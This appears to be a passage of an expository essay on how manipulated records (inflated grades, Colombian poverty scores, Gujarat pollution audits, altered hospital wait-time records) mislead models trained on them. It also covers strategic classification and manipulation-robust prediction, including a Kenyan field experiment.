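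These results don't rule out less formal kinds of self-interest, such as avoiding angry parents or another year of teaching the same pupil. They also don't show that teachers elsewhere act from kindness. Dee and colleagues cite earlier work by Jacob and Levitt, who found cheating in about 5% of Chicago elementary classrooms and found that it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

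The motive for inflating a score matters when a system learns a norm from the scores. Dee and colleagues suggest that inflation was a "cultural norm", but that does not show that teachers endorsed it. A teacher who adds a point to earn a bonus may, like the clinic's coders, still agree that records should be accurate. A teacher who adds it out of kindness may sincerely think that nobody should lose a diploma over one point, and then the same altered score is real evidence of a value, although one that conflicts with accurate marking.

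To test whether teachers inflate scores to protect their school or out of kindness to their pupils, an experiment could have them mark their own pupils' papers under two rules, one where the scores count only towards the school's rating and one where they count only towards the pupil's diploma. If inflation appeared only under the second rule, kindness would be the more likely motive. Comparison data from schools without bonuses would not settle the question, because the pupil's diploma would still depend on the score and a kind teacher would still have a reason to change it. Central marking doesn't settle it either, because a stranger has neither a school to protect nor a familiar pupil to help.

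### England's 2020 algorithm

In 2020 England tried to correct optimistic grades nationwide. In March the government cancelled the summer's exams because of the pandemic, including A levels, which students usually take at 18 and universities use to decide whom to admit. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the students in each subject.

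The grades were much higher than usual. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), they would have raised the share of A-level entries with the top grade, A*, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. The share with a B or better would have risen from 51.1% to 65%.

Teachers could produce such an excess without lying. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day. Suppose ten students would each get an A on a good day and a B on a bad one, and three would have had a bad day. An A is a reasonable prediction for each student, but the teacher has predicted ten As when the class would have earned seven.

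Ofqual's algorithm set the teachers' grades aside, except in small classes, and kept their rankings. For each school and subject, it predicted the share of students who would get at least grade $k$:

$$P_k = c_k + r\,(q_k - p_k)$$

The starting point, $c_k$, is the share of the school's students who reached that grade in recent years. The bracket adjusts for a stronger or weaker year group. Ofqual predicted results for this year's students ($q_k$) and for the school's past students ($p_k$) from their earlier exam results, using national data on how earlier results relate to later ones. The factor $r$ shrinks the adjustment if many students have no earlier results on file.

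In Ofqual's worked example, 19.1% of a school's past students had an A or better. Based on national patterns, the predicted shares were 22.5% for the current group and 18.8% for the past students, and $r$ was 0.89. The school's prediction is therefore 19.1 + 0.89 × (22.5 − 18.8), or about 22.4%, which is roughly eight of its 35 current students. The eight students ranked highest by their teachers would get an A or better, and the ninth would get a B, even if the teacher was sure that all of the top twelve deserved an A. A student's own earlier results affected only the prediction for the group.

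### Right on average, wrong for individuals

Ofqual tested the method on 2019 data, leaving out schools with fewer than ten students in a subject. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it predicted the grades of more than 90% of students to within one grade. In the subjects Ofqual checked for bias, a school's mix of sex, ethnicity and poverty had very little effect on the errors. But the accuracy test assumed that teachers' rankings were correct. "Within one grade" is also a generous standard, because a student can lose a university place over one grade.

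A brilliant student at a school with weak past results stood to lose the most. In Ofqual's illustrative figures, a student in the top tenth nationally on earlier exams has a 36.1% chance of an A*, while a student near the middle has a 0.5% chance. At a school with 20 students in a subject and no A* in recent years, replacing one middling student with one from the top tenth raises the predicted number of A*s by about 0.36. The school would need three such students before the formula predicted a single A*. At a school that usually gets two A*s, the formula would predict about two again, even if nobody there deserved one this year. The grades at both schools can therefore be wrong even when the national total is correct.

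Ofqual's own tests showed this effect. In GCSE English language, an exam for 16-year-olds, the algorithm predicted smaller changes in schools' results between 2018 and 2019 than actually occurred. Ofqual found this reassuring because it suggested that the method would not widen gaps between groups. But it also meant that a school whose teaching had suddenly improved would not get full credit.

Ofqual pointed out that ordinary exams misgrade students too, and that its method was about as accurate as normal marking. This is a fair point about the number of errors, but it is less relevant to who suffers them. An examiner can undermark a strong candidate at any school, while the algorithm's errors fell predictably on strong candidates at schools with weak records. Nothing those students did in their last months of school could have changed the number of top grades available.

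The treatment of small classes was also unfair. No statistical model can reliably predict results for a handful of students, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject. As a result, the algorithm removed optimistic grades from large classes but left them in small ones.

Students protested when they received their calculated A-level grades in August 2020, and the government soon abandoned the algorithm. The official guidance, *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020), gives 17 August as the date of the decision to use teachers' grades instead. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that students could keep their calculated grade if it was higher. Taking the higher of two uncertain estimates pushes results up, so the final grades were even more generous than the teachers' own. A model that treats an A awarded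 in England in 2020 as equal to one from 2019 will overestimate the 2020 students.

### Harvard's cap on A grades

Harvard decided to change how teachers award grades instead of correcting the grades afterwards. Publicising the problem alone seems to have had some effect. Fox News, citing the student newspaper, reports that the share of A grades fell by nearly seven percentage points after Claybaugh's report. Students are unlikely to have become that much worse so quickly, which supports the view that leniency caused part of the earlier rise.

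A Harvard faculty committee wanted a firmer grading rule. Harvard College's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026) describes a collective-action problem in which teachers who grade strictly lose students to those who do not. In May 2026 the faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A grades in each course to 20% of the students plus four, according to Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. The cap begins in autumn 2027, and CBS News' *Harvard will cap number of A grades awarded* reports that Harvard will reassess it after three years. Princeton and Wellesley both introduced caps and repealed them within ten years.

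Like England's algorithm, the cap fixes the number of top grades without regard to the quality of the work. In a course of 100 students, 24 can get an A. If 40 do work that would once have earned an A, 16 of them will get an A-minus instead. However, Harvard's students will know the rule in advance, and their place in the class will depend on work they have actually done.

The faculty also voted to award honours based on each student's average rank within courses instead of their grade average. The two measures mostly give similar results, but some students will do better under one than the other. Harvard College concedes that deciding which is fairer would require "some notion of ground truth", which it does not have.

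### San Diego's placement exam

At the University of California, San Diego, many new students who need maths for their degree take a placement exam, which provides something closer to an independent check on their school grades. Those grades had become more important because the whole University of California stopped considering the SAT and ACT, the two standard American admissions tests, for students entering from 2021. A faculty task force had advised against this.

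UC San Diego's *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025) found that the number of new students with maths skills below high school level grew nearly thirtyfold between 2020 and 2025. By 2025 they made up about one in eight new students, and about one in twelve new students were below middle school level. In 2024 more than a quarter of the students in the lowest remedial course had a perfect average in high school maths. The correlation between maths grades and placement results was only about 0.25, so grades accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in results.

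This is strong evidence that a high maths grade was an unreliable sign of maths skills among the students San Diego admitted. It probably understates how informative grades are among all applicants, because the university had already turned away many people with low grades, and a correlation shrinks when everyone left has similar marks. The thirtyfold rise is also a poor measure of grade inflation, because schools had closed during the pandemic and San Diego had doubled its intake from schools with many low-income pupils. The workgroup also notes that more students now probably have to take the placement exam, since they no longer have SAT scores to use instead.

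San Diego first tried to use grades in a more targeted way, rejecting several hundred applicants to maths-heavy subjects for the 2025 intake partly because of low maths grades. The number of students who needed remedial courses did not fall. The report has since entered a wider debate about admissions. University of California faculty cited it in a May 2026 letter, Daily Bruin (2026) reports, and the university's Academic Senate has proposed a review of how well students are prepared.

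### Predicting success from transcripts

Grade inflation makes transcripts less useful both to admissions staff and to models that predict success from them. A law school admissions dean told Harvard that its grades were "almost useless", and admissions committees said they relied on standardised tests more than they would like. If two-thirds of grades are As, a model has little to distinguish one student from another. It may still appear to work if its developers test it on university grades, because those can be inflated too. When a university changes its grading rules, a model trained on the old transcripts will misjudge the new ones. After 2027, for example, an A-minus from Harvard will often represent work that would previously have earned an A.

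The closest thing to a direct study of such a model is the work on San Diego's Math Index, which predicts whether an applicant will need remedial maths. The workgroup designed it to learn from past students' placement results, which teachers at their old schools played no part in recording. Its inputs include grades, the maths courses a student took and the high school the student attended. In early versions, the workgroup tested whether all Californian high schools graded to the same standard and found strong evidence that they did not.

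Including the school should make the predictions more accurate on average, but it brings back the problem with England's algorithm. Two applicants with identical transcripts can get different predictions because of how earlier students from their schools performed. A well-prepared applicant from a school that inflates grades will look worse than one from a school that doesn't.

How much this matters depends on how the university uses the index. The workgroup considered refusing places in maths-heavy subjects to anyone above a certain predicted risk, in which case an applicant whose risk was overestimated could lose a place. It also considered using the index to keep a running estimate of how many remedial places the university would need. If an applicant has a 25% chance of accepting an offer and a 60% chance of needing remedial maths, the university adds 0.15 to the total. A thousand such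 offers would mean about 150 students in remedial courses. Errors about individuals largely cancel in that total if the predictions are right on average.

A strict cut-off would also make the index harder to check, because the university would never see how rejected applicants would have performed. The workgroup therefore suggests admitting a small random sample of students without using the index, then comparing the index's predictions for them with their placement results. San Diego's rules allow such an experiment for up to 2% of admitted students.

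## Self-reported data: a field experiment in Kenya and poverty scores in Colombia

Colombian records suggest that local officials moved families under a poverty line, much as teachers in New York moved pupils over a pass mark. In the early 1990s Colombia's government decided to direct more social spending to the poor and needed a way to identify them. Municipalities sent interviewers door to door for a survey known as the Census of the Poor, which asked about housing, schooling, work and income. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the survey's records on about 18 million urban residents from 1994 to 2003.

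A computer program converted the answers into a score from 0 for the poorest families to 100 for the richest. The score combined weighted points for utilities, housing, education and the make-up of the family, including its income per head. City families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance, and after 2002 eligibility for benefits such as housing improvements and food for the elderly also depended on the score. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality conducted the interviews and processed the answers itself.

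### After officials learned the formula

At first, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify. Municipalities held unusually many interviews before mayoral elections, especially in 1997. The extra interviews may have won votes, but they did not make the records false. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, scores bunched just below the eligibility line, and the bunching grew until 2003.

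Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 offer a comparison, because nobody's benefits depended on them. Camacho and Conover calculated scores from those surveys and found no jump at 47, so a change in the economy is unlikely to have caused the jump in the official scores. The balance of interviews between poorer and richer neighbourhoods also hardly changed, which suggests that the cause was not officials getting better at finding poor families.

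Camacho and Conover also recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the recorded scores, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers rather than the final score. The researchers also looked for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical. One municipality had recorded about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. About 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 national survey.

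That is about 2% of the 18 million, but it is not a misreporting rate, because poor neighbours can honestly give similar answers and the search would miss an official who altered one family's answers at a time. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) cite Camacho and Conover's estimate that the manipulation was equivalent to 7% of Colombia's national health and social security budget.

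The published version of the Colombian study, Camacho and Conover (2011), reports that the jump at the line was larger where mayoral elections were closer. This suggests politicians wanted votes. A mayor could not serve two terms in a row, but could still help the party's next candidate. Families had their own reasons to cheat, and there were stories of people hiding possessions and even borrowing children.

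The score already decided who got insurance before 1998, but the bunching appeared only after officials learned how to produce a qualifying score. The distortion therefore seems to have depended on knowledge of the rule as well as on the reward.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury announces a rule for classifying people. The Contestant sees the rule and can change his features (the information about him that the rule uses), though this takes money or effort. The Jury must classify him by the changed features, but wants the classification that was correct for the original ones.

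Suppose that insurance is worth $100 to a Colombian family, and that each point off its score costs $20 in effort and risk. With the cutoff at 47, families with true scores as high as 52 will cheat to qualify. A government that foresees this can lower the cutoff to 42, so that only the families it meant to help, those with true scores up to 47, find it worthwhile to qualify. But a family with a true score of 45 then has to cheat to get insurance it deserves.

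In this example, the cost of changing a score is the difference between the costs of the old and new scores. For costs of this kind, Hardt and colleagues found efficient algorithms for learning a nearly optimal rule. For the general problem, however, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can always find even a rule that small changes would not improve, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

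Strategic classification usually starts with honest training data, and people begin to game the rule only after they learn it. A developer with honest data knows how people behave without the incentive and has to predict only how the incentive will change that behavior. The developer at the clinic with 190 codes lacked honest data because the coders had already falsified the records. Those codes were also labels, whereas research on strategic classification mostly concerns inputs. Podimata's (2025) survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, leaves manipulated labels to a separate literature.

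Retraining turns the first problem into the second. Once a rule is in use, new data come from people who are already responding to it, so a developer who trains the next model on those data is in much the same position as the clinic's developer.

### Less weight on what is cheap to fake

A designer can instead allow for the response in advance. Suppose a rule pays $\beta$ for each extra text message a person sends, and sending $m$ more texts than usual costs that person $\tfrac{1}{2}cm^2$ in money and trouble. The person gains most by sending $\beta/c$ extra texts, so behaviour shifts more when the reward is high or the cost is low. With several behaviours, $\beta$ becomes a list of weights and $C$ a table of costs. The rule that Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight propose minimises

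$$E\left[\left(y - \alpha - \beta'(x + C^{-1}\beta)\right)^2\right]$$

where $y$ is the right payment, $\alpha$ is a constant and $x$ is the person's behaviour without incentives. Ordinary regression minimises the same expression without the term $C^{-1}\beta$, as if nobody would respond.

Suppose a programme wants to pay people according to their income, which it infers from texts sent and calls received. Each behaviour has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. When nobody fakes their behaviour, the right payment is $3 per unit of texts plus $1 per unit of calls. Nobody can fake incoming calls, but half of the users can fake texts, and they add two units of texts for each dollar the programme pays per unit. The programme has a fixed budget, so it deducts the average overpayment from everyone.

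With a weight of 3 on texts, the fakers add six units and collect an extra $18. After the deduction, they are $9 ahead and everyone else is $9 behind, so the average squared error is 81. With a weight of 1, they add only two units, and faking puts them $1 ahead and everyone else $1 behind. The lower weight also discards some real information about income, which adds 4 to the average squared error, for a total of 5.

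| How the designer sets the weight on texts | Weight | Error on the data used to set it | Error once people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on honest data | 3.00 | 0 | 81 |
| Retrained once on the latest data | 0.30 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| Retrained twice | 2.75 | 0.7 | 57.4 |
| Ignoring texts | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Allowing for faking in advance | 1.00 | 4 | 5 |

Texts are three times as informative as calls in honest data, but the best rule gives the two equal weight. Ignoring texts would be worse, because even a behaviour that people can fake carries some information.

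Retraining makes the weight on texts swing between extremes. After users respond to the first rule, nine-tenths of the variation in texts comes from faking, so the regression cuts the weight to 0.30. Faking then almost stops, texts look trustworthy again, and the next regression raises the weight to 2.75. This third rule fits its training data very well but fails once users respond to it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, found a similar cycle in a simulation with three behaviours, an example they chose to show how much damage manipulation can do. In another simulation, based on real phone users, about four rounds of retraining did nearly as well as the robust rule, but further rounds made the results worse.

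The errors in this example arise because only some people can fake. If everyone could fake equally well, all users would add the same number of texts and the deduction would cancel the effect. The ranking would stay accurate, although everyone would have wasted effort on the extra texts.

### Why the designer has to commit

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows the same trade-off in an economic model. If a decision responds more strongly to someone's data, that person manipulates the data more, and the data become less informative. The designer of the decision rule should therefore give the data less weight than their apparent accuracy would justify.

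The weight at which retraining would change nothing is higher than the best weight. In the example it is about 1.21, because a regression on the behaviour that 1.21 produces would return 1.21. The error there is about 5.4, slightly worse than the 5 for a weight of 1. The regression gives too high a weight because it treats current behaviour as fixed and does not account for the faking that a higher weight would cause.

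A designer who chooses the lower weight has to stick to it. Frankel and Kartik's slides, *Improving Information*, explain that the designer will later want to put more weight on the data. With a weight of 1, half of the variation in texts is real, and a regression on the new data would give a weight of 1.5. Switching to 1.5 would reduce the error to 4.5 at first, but the error would rise to 7.3 once users adjusted. A government can perhaps keep to the lower weight by fixing its formula in law. Competing lenders will find this harder, since each gains by making the best use of the current data.

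### Paying Kenyans to look rich

Phone apps in Kenya lend money based on how applicants use their phones, and 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding at the time of the experiment. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and took $30,000 in a day. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitated these lenders, and 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi agreed to install it. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to its guess about a characteristic such as income. The true values came mainly from a survey that participants answered when they joined.

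The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, texts and battery level, but not the content of messages. In some weeks participants received a flat payment whatever they did, so the app recorded their normal behaviour. In other weeks it offered randomly chosen rewards for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Comparing these weeks showed how much each behaviour changed for each cent of reward, and so how hard it was to change.

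Outgoing texts and calls were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier to change than calls. The researchers estimated that paying a typical user one cent per text would lead them to send about 29 more texts a week, while paying one cent per call would lead them to make only about two more calls a week. A user at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as a user at the 10th.

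In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for instance, that they were high earners. The app chose at random between an ordinary rule and a robust rule that allowed for manipulation. Each rule used at most three behaviours, so that people could understand it on a small screen. These were the two rules for income, in cents per action:

| Behaviour | Estimated cost of changing it ($c$) | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
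|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Text sent or received, 6pm to 10pm | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Call made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, which were costly to change, and cut the weight on sent texts by almost three-quarters.

Some participants saw only the challenge. Others also saw the formula in plain words and had a calculator with sliders to test what different behaviour would earn. Across all the challenges, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the formula rewarded when people couldn't see it, compared with 75.4% when they could.

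The next table gives the typical error in payments (the root mean squared error) across all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's when people knew the formula, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The two rules performed about equally well when people did not know it. Publishing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule and publishing it would have limited the increase to about 9%, so a designer who has to explain decisions to the public can lose much less accuracy by using the robust rule.

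The result for income alone is weaker. The robust rule's error was $0.19 lower when people knew the formula, but this could easily be due to chance. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so neither rule was good at finding high earners. The researchers' model predicted that the ordinary rule's error would reach $7.78 once the rule was published, far above the observed $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rule was much closer, at $4.02 compared with an actual error of $4.13.

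The phone records accurately showed the extra calls participants made, but they became misleading as evidence of income because the extra calls didn't raise anyone's income. Podimata distinguishes such gaming from improvement, as when an applicant studies harder to meet an admission standard and becomes a better student. A rule that penalises everything people can easily change could discourage improvement as well as gaming.

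### Measuring the cost of faking

The robust rule needs estimates of how hard each behaviour is to change, and few organisations can run a months-long experiment to get them. Björkegren and colleagues instead asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The correlation between their predictions and the experimental measurements was only 0.30. According to the online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), respondents thought texts were nearly as hard to change as calls, but in the experiment, calls were more than ten times harder. In simulations, rules based on these guesses achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

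Costs also change, because calls may get cheaper and people discover new tricks. The researchers tried to anticipate this by holding focus groups on the best ways to change each behaviour and sharing the ideas with participants. But if someone released a program that sent texts automatically, the designer would have to measure the cost of sending texts again.

The method is harder to apply where people have already adapted to an earlier rule. The appendix shows how to estimate normal behaviour and costs together in that case, but the estimates depend more on the model being right, and the designer must still vary the rewards at random. The designer also needs true labels, which in Nairobi depended on honest answers about income in the first survey.

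The robust rule can also be less accurate for honest people. In the two-behaviour example, someone who naturally sends two more units of texts than average should receive $6 for them, but the robust rule pays only $2. In Kenya, the robust rule's error was on average only about 2% higher when nobody had a reason to change their behaviour.

Weighting answers by how hard they are to fake would probably have done little for Colombia. A family may find it harder to fake its schooling than to hide a television, but an official who cheats when entering the data can easily change any answer unless someone else goes back to the house to check.

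## Audit records: a randomised trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

An audit is a formal version of going back to the house. The auditor has no part in running the business, takes measurements by a standard method and can lose a licence for filing false reports. Courts, regulators and researchers therefore tend to treat audit records as the truth and test other records against them, and a developer who needs reliable labels for a model has good reason to do the same. But the firm under audit usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so an auditor may lose a client by reporting a violation and will attract more clients with a reputation for leniency.

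### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe rules that looked strict. A team of four people with technical degrees had to visit each plant three times a year, measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

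Prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but plants paid 24,000 on average, and both auditors and plants said that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly reviewed them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator ignored them.

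The trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed audit system and left 240 under the old one. Under the reform, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

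### Readings just under the limit

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Nobody had told the auditors to expect this, and the results did not affect their pay. The figures below are derived from the study's regressions and cover eight air and water pollutants.

| Share of readings | Auditors | Back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, within the legal limit | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
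| Reformed system, within the legal limit | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |
| Old system, at 75% to 100% of the limit | 36.7% | 9.7% | 27.0 points |
| Reformed system, at 75% to 100% of the limit | 17.9% | 9.4% | 8.5 points |

Duflo and colleagues summarise the first row by saying that 29% of audits under the old system falsely reported compliance. The misreporting rate is higher, about 34% (28.8 out of 84.5), because its denominator excludes the readings that auditors reported as violations.

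The misreporting was worse for particulates, the fine soot and dust from boilers. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, while the back-checks found 59%. Auditors placed 73% of plants in the narrow band just under the limit, while the back-checks found 19% there.

The back-checks were widely spread, with more very low readings and more high ones than the auditors' reports. If the bunching had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning up just enough to comply or the regulator setting the limit at a level most plants could barely meet, the back-checks would have bunched too. An auditor had little reason to pay to measure a clean plant's pollution when an invented figure just under the limit would satisfy the regulator, so the false readings concealed good performance as well as bad.

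Auditors booked their visits in advance, so plants could have run their filters harder on the day. This may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it, because plants in the reformed system also knew the dates and their gap was far smaller.

### What the reform changed

The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end them. For particulates, auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

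In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Across the trial, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when working under the reformed system. This is good evidence that the reform changed how auditors reported, rather than merely attracting more honest ones.

Plants also reduced their actual pollution once auditors had less reason to misreport. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than in the comparison group, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

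The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

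### Which parts of the reform mattered

Every plant in the reformed system was subject to random allocation, central pay and back-checks together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues make a sensible argument, which the trial did not test, that each part needed the others. Auditors could simply pocket higher pay if nobody checked their work. With back-checks alone, auditors who wanted plants to hire them again would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

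Pay for accuracy started a year after the other reforms, so its effect can be roughly estimated on its own. Auditors' readings in the reformed system had been drifting down as plants grew cleaner, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay began. There was no such jump under the old system. The estimate assumes that nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a back-check, presumably because they realised that another could follow.

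Comparing the same audit firm's work under both systems rules out some other explanations. If auditors had become more honest because they were richer or knew that researchers were watching, each firm should have improved equally under both systems.

Gujarat's regulator approved changes to its scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015 that cited the study, according to 3ie, which supported the research. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says the new guidelines require random assignment of auditors and checks on their accuracy.

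India introduced national audit rules in 2025, but it is less clear that they remove the old incentive. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that projects will be randomly assigned to auditors, who may not have financial ties to the firms they audit. But Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules leave fees to later government guidelines. If plants still pay their auditors directly, the national scheme will lack one part of the package that worked in Gujarat. Enforcement is another weak point. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat had reason to clean up because their regulator punished the worst offenders, but almost half of the 11,562 posts at the state pollution boards were vacant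 in March 2025.

### What a model would learn from the old readings

Duflo and colleagues did not train a model on the audit reports, so the effects described here are inferred from their figures. A model trained on the old system's particulate readings would predict that 93% of plants comply, when only about 41% do. It would also predict much the same reading for most plants, a little under the limit of 150 milligrams, whatever fuel they burned or filters they had, because an auditor who took no measurement could not record the difference. The model would be little help to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors. Anomaly detection could be misleading, since it would flag the rare readings far from the limit, which are probably the most likely to be real.

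Mixing records from the two systems would cause a different error. Auditors' readings were about 0.10 standard deviations higher in the reformed system, although the plants polluted less. A model that treated the readings as accurate would estimate that the reform had increased pollution.

The readings are also poor evidence of what the auditors thought an audit should be. Before the trial, auditors, plants and the regulator all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. A value learner would have needed those conversations to learn this, because the reports look as if the auditors who wrote them approved of them.

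### Correcting predictions with a random back-check

A regulator that cannot change the incentive can still measure the damage. Suppose 10,000 plants each have one audit reading, and auditors report 8,450 of them as compliant. The regulator picks 200 of those 8,450 at random, measures them again and finds 68 over the limit. The estimated misreporting rate $\hat m$ is 68 out of 200, or 34%, and its 95% interval is

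$$\hat m \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat m(1-\hat m)}{n}} = 0.34 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.34 \times 0.66}{200}} = 0.34 \pm 0.066$$

or about 27% to 41%. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many back-checks.

Auditors who depend on the plants for work have no reason to invent violations. If none do, the true chance that a plant with characteristics $x$ complies is

$$P(\text{compliant} \mid x) = P(\text{reported compliant} \mid x) \times (1 - m)$$

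where $m$ is the true misreporting rate. A model trained on the reports predicts the first term on the right. Its average prediction of 84.5% becomes 56%, with a range of 50% to 61% from the uncertainty in $m$. A plant with a 90% chance of a compliant report has about a 59% chance of really complying.

This correction assumes that false reports are equally common among all kinds of plant. Suppose the sample contains 100 textile plants, of which 50 fail, and 100 chemical plants, of which 18 fail. A textile plant with a 90% prediction then has a 45% chance of complying, while a chemical plant with the same prediction has a 74% chance. Separate corrections are fairer but less precise, because each uses only half the sample. The interval for textile plants extends ten points either side of the estimate.

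The sample has to be random, unlike the one the inspector general took of Humana's diagnosis codes. Pollution also varies from day to day, so a plant with an honest reading of 140 milligrams may measure 160 at the back-check, and the regulator would wrongly count the first reading as false. Back-checking some of the reported violations as well would show how often readings cross the limit by chance.

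Back-checks also miss plants that file no audit. In each year of the trial, roughly 30% of plants filed none, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that these included especially dirty plants under the old system. The researchers also warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. The colleges that did the back-checks in the trial had little reason to collude, because they were not allowed to audit these plants.

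### Edit histories

Many electronic records carry another kind of audit record, which software writes automatically. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* describes the audit log in nearly all hospital record systems, which records who opened a file, when, from where, and what they changed. Courts already use such logs. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* recounts the case of a patient who died of a blood clot in the lung the day after a doctor sent them home. The log proved that, after the death, the doctor had added to the chart that the patient had declined a heart test.

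In April 2012 a national statistics agency noticed anomalies in Canberra Hospital's emergency department data. Investigators used a log to study thousands of changes to the records. The territory's Auditor-General found that staff had probably altered about 11,700 records since 2009 to make waits look shorter, according to the ACT Legislative Assembly's *Review of Auditor-General's Report No. 6 of 2012* (2012). For patients due to be seen within 30 minutes, the changes inflated the hospital's results by at least 19% in the last year examined. An executive admitted to making many of the changes and blamed pressure to improve the published figures. The Auditor-General found no evidence that anyone had ordered the changes.

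The log helped to separate suspicious edits from routine ones. The ACT Legislative Assembly's *Transcript of Evidence* (2012) describes six employees, identifiable in the log, who corrected records in the days after a patient's visit, as their job required. Most of the suspicious changes came from two shared logins, "nurse" and "bedman". The executive admitted to using both, but claimed to have started in late 2010 and worked almost always in the early morning or evening. The log contained changes from 2009 and many from office hours, so the auditors thought that other people had probably altered records too. They could not identify them because staff shared the logins and every computer had the same ID in the log. Washington's police records had similarly weak controls on editing.

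Even the authorised corrections were biased, because staff reviewed only the records that had missed a target. Suppose 70 of 100 patients are really seen in time, but clerical errors put five of them on the late list and five late patients on the punctual list. The errors cancel out, so the record correctly shows 70. If staff review only the late list, they will find and fix five errors, and the record will wrongly show 75 even though each edit was accurate. A developer who compared the first and final versions could detect this bias, because all the edits would favour the hospital.

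The ACT Health Directorate's *Quarterly Performance Report Q1 September 2012* (2012) says that it corrected all the affected datasets back to 2008–09. The corrected data should be better for training a model, but some errors may remain, since the Auditor-General had found the log too poor to establish exactly how far the results were overstated. Some logs do not keep old versions of the data. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* found that one hospital's access logs did not keep them for items such as medication lists, so the researchers had to use a year of earlier data to reconstruct what doctors' message inboxes had contained.

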